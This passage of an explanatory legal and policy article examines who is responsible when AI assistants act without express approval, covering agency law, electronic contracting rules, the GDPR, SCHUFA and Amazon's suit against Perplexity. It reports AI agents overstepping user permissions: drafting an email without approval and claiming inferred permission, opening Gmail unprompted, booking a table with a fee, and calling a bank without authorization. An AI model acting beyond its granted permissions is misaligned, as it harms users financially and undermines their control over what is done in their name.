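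The five agents were Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Michael and Roesner found that these agents had almost no precise policies or automatic enforcement that didn't rely on AI, though they could test only what a user can see. All except ChatGPT's agent mode asked for approval at least sometimes. Agent mode controls a remote browser, and the researchers found no way to set permissions for it. It opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required.

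The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow," "Needs approval" or "Blocked." It once created an email draft without asking, even under "Needs approval." When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. This inference resembles the predicted permissions that Wu and colleagues studied, but the user had not chosen prediction and couldn't turn it off without blocking the tool. Codex also had an automated reviewer, but it was off by default and users could switch it on for a session.

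Withdrawing permission was sometimes difficult too. Once Claude Cowork had access to a folder, the researchers found no way to revoke it within the app. New sessions started without that access, but older ones kept it if the user reopened them. Commercial agents did better at this than the 21 research proposals, only six of which clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later.

Surveys from later in 2026 describe a similar gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and identifies two main unsolved problems: checking authority at each tool call, and limiting what a series of permitted actions can do together. Zhou and Zhang observe that MCP and A2A standardize authentication and broad scopes, while the research systems tie authority to particular operations.

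For now, a cautious resident would have to rely mainly on settings for individual tools. If the courier's connection lists cancelling and tracking as separate tools, the resident could set cancelling to "Blocked" and leave tracking on. The parcel would then arrive even if the hub was wrong, and the resident would have to cancel unwanted deliveries themselves.

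## Who is legally responsible for an action nobody expressly approved?

If the resident hasn't blocked cancellations, the courier takes the parcel back to its depot and someone has to pay for that. Contract law determines whether the cancellation counts as the resident's act, while data protection law determines whether a company was allowed to use "away" in this way. The courier may therefore be entitled to rely on a cancellation that the assistant's maker had no right to send.

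### When one person acts for another

The law of agency covers people who act on someone else's behalf. Suppose a shop owner asks an employee to order up to $500 of paper. The employee has *actual authority* to do what they reasonably believe the owner wants, based on what the owner has said and done. This can include steps nobody mentioned, such as paying for delivery.

Now suppose the employee has ordered from the same supplier for years, the owner never told the supplier about the $500 limit, and the employee orders $800 of paper. The supplier can probably hold the owner to the contract because the employee had *apparent authority*, which depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the owner said or did. The employee's own claim of permission wouldn't be enough. The owner would then have to pay the supplier but may be able to recover the loss from the employee.

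If the employee had neither kind of authority, the owner can still accept the order afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The owner must know the important facts, and can accept through conduct, such as selling the paper. Without ratification, the order doesn't bind the owner, and the employee may have to compensate the supplier for claiming authority they didn't have.

Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, because it can't agree to act for someone, owe them loyalty or pay damages. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. UNCITRAL (2025), a guide from the UN's trade law commission, likewise describes automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. Similarly, a vending machine makes contracts for its owner without being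 the owner's agent.

The user of an AI assistant can be worse off than someone who hired a careless person, because a tool's output usually counts as the act of whoever uses it, while an employee's order may not bind the owner if the employee had no authority. The test for actual authority would also suit Matt Robb's complaint about Muse quite well. A human helper with permission to answer his messages might reasonably have been expected to check with him before sending a stranger to his home, regardless of which box he had ticked.

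Courts may still borrow from agency law when they decide how far a tool's acts bind its user. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, relays the case of Jason Yeh, an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he was charged a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The restaurant had no obvious way to know that he had asked only for a search. If he had learned of the booking and gone to the dinner, he could hardly have denied accepting the booking.

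### Contracts that software makes

The main US rules come from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent," although the program is not legally an agent. Under the version in Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A user therefore can't avoid a purchase just because they never saw it.

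The Act is less helpful when a program exceeds its instructions. Its drafters had in mind software that stays within its programming, though in their official comments they anticipated programs that learn and left courts to adapt the rules.

The Act lets people undo some errors. If someone types "11" instead of "1" on a shop's website and the site offers no chance to correct it, they can cancel the effect of the mistake if they tell the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and haven't benefited from them. But the rule, as set out in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, covers an error "made by the individual" in dealing with an electronic agent. In the "away" chain, the resident's assistant, not the resident, made the mistake while dealing with the courier's software, so the ordinary law of mistake and the courier's terms would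 apply instead.

A correction step might not have helped. A person who sees "Cancel this delivery?" may notice that they pressed the wrong button, but an assistant that has inferred that the house is empty would probably confirm the cancellation.

UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with unexpected actions, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it. It attributes an automated system's action according to the procedure the parties have agreed. Without such an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify that person, the law's accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited from the action and what is usual in the trade. An unexpected result doesn't by itself prevent the action from being attributed to that person.

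An optional article then limits what the other party may do with a surprising action. The other party can't rely on it if both of these are true:

- The person responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it.

Suppose a country has enacted both articles and its courts apply them to the cancelled delivery. The resident deployed the assistant and was supposed to benefit from it, so the cancellation would probably count as the resident's. Whether the courier could rely on it would then depend largely on the message:

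| Situation | Could the resident have expected the cancellation? | Should the courier have known it was unexpected? | Can the courier rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The resident allowed only tracking, and the message is "Cancel today's delivery" | Probably not | Probably not | Probably yes |
| The message adds that the user asked only for tracking and that "away" came from a phone's location | Probably not | Yes | Probably no |
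| The resident told the assistant to cancel deliveries whenever the hub reports "away" | Yes | Makes no difference | Yes |

The test awkwardly gives the courier more protection when it receives less information. Courts could correct this by asking what a sensible courier should have found out. A company that knows AI assistants often overreach might then need to ask for some sign of approval before cancelling, but no settled rule requires this yet.

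The resident may also have no contract with the courier, since the shop usually hires it. The article then wouldn't directly settle anything between the resident and the courier, and the resident would have to take up the missing parcel with the shop. Businesses that trade regularly can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance whose actions count. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but only for contracts between businesses.

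Courts have already held people to surprising automated deals. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, caused other customers' accounts to buy ether from a trading firm, B2C2, at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2 sued, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. To decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew when writing and running the program. That approach suits a program that always gives the same output for the same input. It is harder to apply to a language model, because no programmer chose the assistant's message to the courier.

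### Using "away" for another purpose

The resident needs no legal ground to automate their own heating, because the GDPR exempts what people do purely as part of their household life. It still applies to the companies whose servers process the data, and it places most of the duties on the *controller*, the company that decides why and how to process personal data.

Under *purpose limitation*, a controller must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Compatibility depends partly on the link between the original and new purposes, the setting in which the controller collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. Using presence data to find a broken heating sensor would probably be compatible with heating, but selling it to an insurer almost certainly wouldn't be. If the controller relied on consent for heating,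 it would generally need fresh consent, or another legal ground, before using the data for parcels.

Consent under the GDPR must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous," and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. If a resident connects an assistant to a hub to switch the lights, that hardly looks like specific consent to decisions about deliveries. The assistant's maker could argue instead that it needed the data to provide the service the resident had signed up for. That argument would be easier to defend if the resident had asked the assistant to manage parcels, not just track them.

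The GDPR also requires data to be accurate. A resident who was asleep upstairs could demand that the company correct the record saying they were out, but the parcel would already be gone.

Stricter rules apply to *special category data*, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. A company may process this data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EU Court of Justice has held that the rules can also cover data that reveals such facts indirectly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, they covered publishing the name of an official's partner, because the name could reveal the official's sexual orientation. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, customers' orders for non-prescription medicines counted as health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves.

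A single "away" status reveals nothing sensitive about a resident, but a record of absences at the same hours as a religious service might, as might a pharmacy's delivery notice in their mailbox. It remains unclear which possible inferences bring data under the strict rules. A capable model can infer something sensitive from almost any mailbox, so if that possibility were enough, the rules would apply to nearly everything an assistant reads.

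### SCHUFA and automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. The person usually also has the right to get human review and contest the result.

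The leading case began when a German lender refused a woman a loan. The lender had received a negative credit assessment from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score. It told her the score and explained its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

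The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The national court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost every case. The Court therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

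The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the woman could ask the lender for an explanation, but the lender generally didn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to explain. The Court left the German court to decide whether a national law authorized the scoring, but expressed serious doubts that the law in question was valid.

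The "away" chain has a similar gap. The courier can't explain why the hub inferred that the house was empty, and the hub's maker can reply that the hub only reported a status. The hub's inference also resembles a score in the ways that mattered to the Court, because software evaluates someone's location and movements, and other systems act on the result without checking it.

But Article 22 applies only when the effect is serious enough. A colder living room clearly doesn't meet that threshold and a late parcel usually doesn't, but a missed insulin delivery might. In a later case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a customer was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month. The Court ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to a real explanation of how the company had used her data, but it did not examine how serious the effect had to be.

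The closest household parallel is the vacuum's maker and the insurer. If the maker used the cleaning times to calculate a burglary risk for each home, and the insurer refused almost everyone with a high risk, the maker would be in much the same position as SCHUFA. If it sent only the cleaning times and the insurer calculated the risk, the insurer would be making the decision. (Both would still need a legal ground for sharing and using the data.)

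The judgment leaves other parts of the chain unsettled. SCHUFA sold scores so that businesses could decide about contracts, but a hub's maker may not know that an assistant uses "away" to cancel parcels. The Court did not say whether a company makes a decision when it does not know how others will use its inference. The assistant also fits awkwardly under Article 22, which protects people from decisions that others make about them, because the assistant is supposed to act for the resident. And if all the processing happens on a device in the resident's home, there may be no company to hold responsible as a controller.

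### What regulators advise

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI*, an early assessment of AI agents. The ICO states that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they develop, deploy or integrate. The new risks it lists include companies setting purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks, agents processing more data than a task needs, and unintended inferences about sensitive matters. The ICO also warns that it may be hard to determine which company in a supply chain is the controller.

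The ICO found that a system's design affects how the law applies, giving the example of agents connected to databases that their tasks don't require. An assistant that only needs to switch the lights but can read a hub's entire status feed fits that description. The report presents early thoughts rather than binding guidance, and the regulator planned to consult on new guidance about automated decisions during 2026. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 departs from EU law by allowing more automated decisions, subject to safeguards, while keeping tighter limits for special category data. *SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

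Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026) reported on October 27 that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, urges people not to give AI agents permanent authorizations. The authority also recommends setting "clear limits" and reviewing an agent's memory and history. Robb might have been better off choosing "Allow One Time," and a user who reviewed the memory could find an ignored suggestion stored as a preference.

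However, the advice leaves the work to users. Without permanent permissions, they will see more prompts, which many people approve without reading. The advice also does not protect the friends and colleagues whose messages an agent reads, which is the concern the Irish regulator raised in its statement.

### What if the platform objects?

A user's permission may not be enough if the agent must use someone else's website. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms.

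Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. She reasoned that having a customer's permission did not necessarily mean having Amazon's, according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*.

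The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order on August 4. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how much depended on the way Comet works:

1. The browser on the user's own computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers tell the assistant what to do on the page.
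4. The browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the court held that the user accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court's view that the assistant is "a tool, not a person." The court also noted that Amazon's reading of the anti-hacking law might expose ordinary users to criminal penalties.

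The court limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on these facts. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate its customers through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who runs the blog, suggests that Amazon might be able to sue the users instead if they are the ones accessing the site. He also expects courts to examine how much an AI company does to help its users, which could make outcomes hard to predict.

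Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider on August 18 (FindLaw), and the court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon shifted to contract law in an amended complaint (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on that complaint. The August ruling settled only whether Amazon was likely enough to win under the anti-hacking laws to justify an order before trial.

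Amazon also blocked Muse from its store that September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent. Amazon told reporters that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta has said that Muse can't see people's passwords. The Comet ruling may protect Muse less, because Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta can't use Perplexity's argument that none of its own computers did so. Wilson Sonsini advises AI companies to avoid such connections.

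Banks are now part of the same argument. Vogel describes reports in October of agents operating inside customers' accounts, including one that called a bank to file a complaint without authorization. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and the White House adviser David Sacks replied that customers had shared their data willingly. Both can be right, because a customer can decide who sees their balance but the bank still has to deal with the agent's mistakes.

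In the "away" chain, the courier's terms could likewise ban agents. The cancellation might then breach those terms even if the resident had authorized it, though the courier would have little ground to object if its own software had accepted the request.

### Who should bear the loss?

The case for making the user pay is simplest from the courier's side. The user chose the assistant, connected the accounts and gets the benefit, while the courier can't see what the user told the assistant. If users could disown any action they regretted, most businesses would either refuse to deal with their agents or demand so much proof that delegating would save no time.

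But users can do little to prevent most mistakes. They can't inspect the model, and they may not find out what it did. Vogel cites a public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025, in which the median incident took 70 days to come to light and security controls detected only 11. Incidents that reach a public record aren't typical, but a user who learns of a mistake after two months has little chance to limit the harm.

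A developer can improve a model's behavior for everyone and spread the cost across all its customers. That favors making the developer liable for general faults, such as ignoring explicit limits. It is a poor reason to make the developer liable for every unwanted action, because the developer doesn't know whether a particular resident wants a particular parcel, and another company's sensor may have wrongly reported that the resident was away. Full liability would probably lead developers to charge more or remove useful functions, including for people who depend on them.

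The deployer, the company that turns a model into a product, chooses the tools, the default permissions and the wording of the prompts. (For Muse, Meta is both developer and deployer.) A deployer can often prevent a loss more cheaply than the user can. Suppose a wrongly cancelled parcel costs the resident $10. In the home where 32% of "away" reports are false, each automatic cancellation costs the resident an expected $3.20. If the deployer could add a check with the resident for a few cents, it should, and making it pay for wrong cancellations would give it a reason to.

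In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its chatbot, which had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The case was fairly easy because the chatbot spoke for the airline on its own website. An assistant that acts for a customer through another company's service raises harder questions.

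According to Vogel, companies can no longer avoid civil liability in California by arguing that an AI acted autonomously, but the injured person still has to show what the company did wrong. Vogel also mentions a proposal by Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

The law can hold different parties responsible for different purposes. It could let the courier rely on a normal-looking cancellation and let the resident recover the loss from the assistant's maker. UNCITRAL's Model Law allows this because it doesn't affect a user's claims against the company that provides the system. This seems the fairest arrangement when the assistant exceeded a limit that the resident had set or that any sensible helper would have understood. If the resident had asked the assistant to cancel whenever the hub reported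 "away," they should probably bear the loss, unless the hub was defective or its maker had exaggerated its accuracy.

Recovering the money may be difficult in practice, because the company's terms may limit its liability and few people will sue over one parcel. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It also lets a court presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, which matters because the company usually holds the records of what its assistant did. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so a resident who fell ill after the heating went down might have a claim. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of a second delivery.
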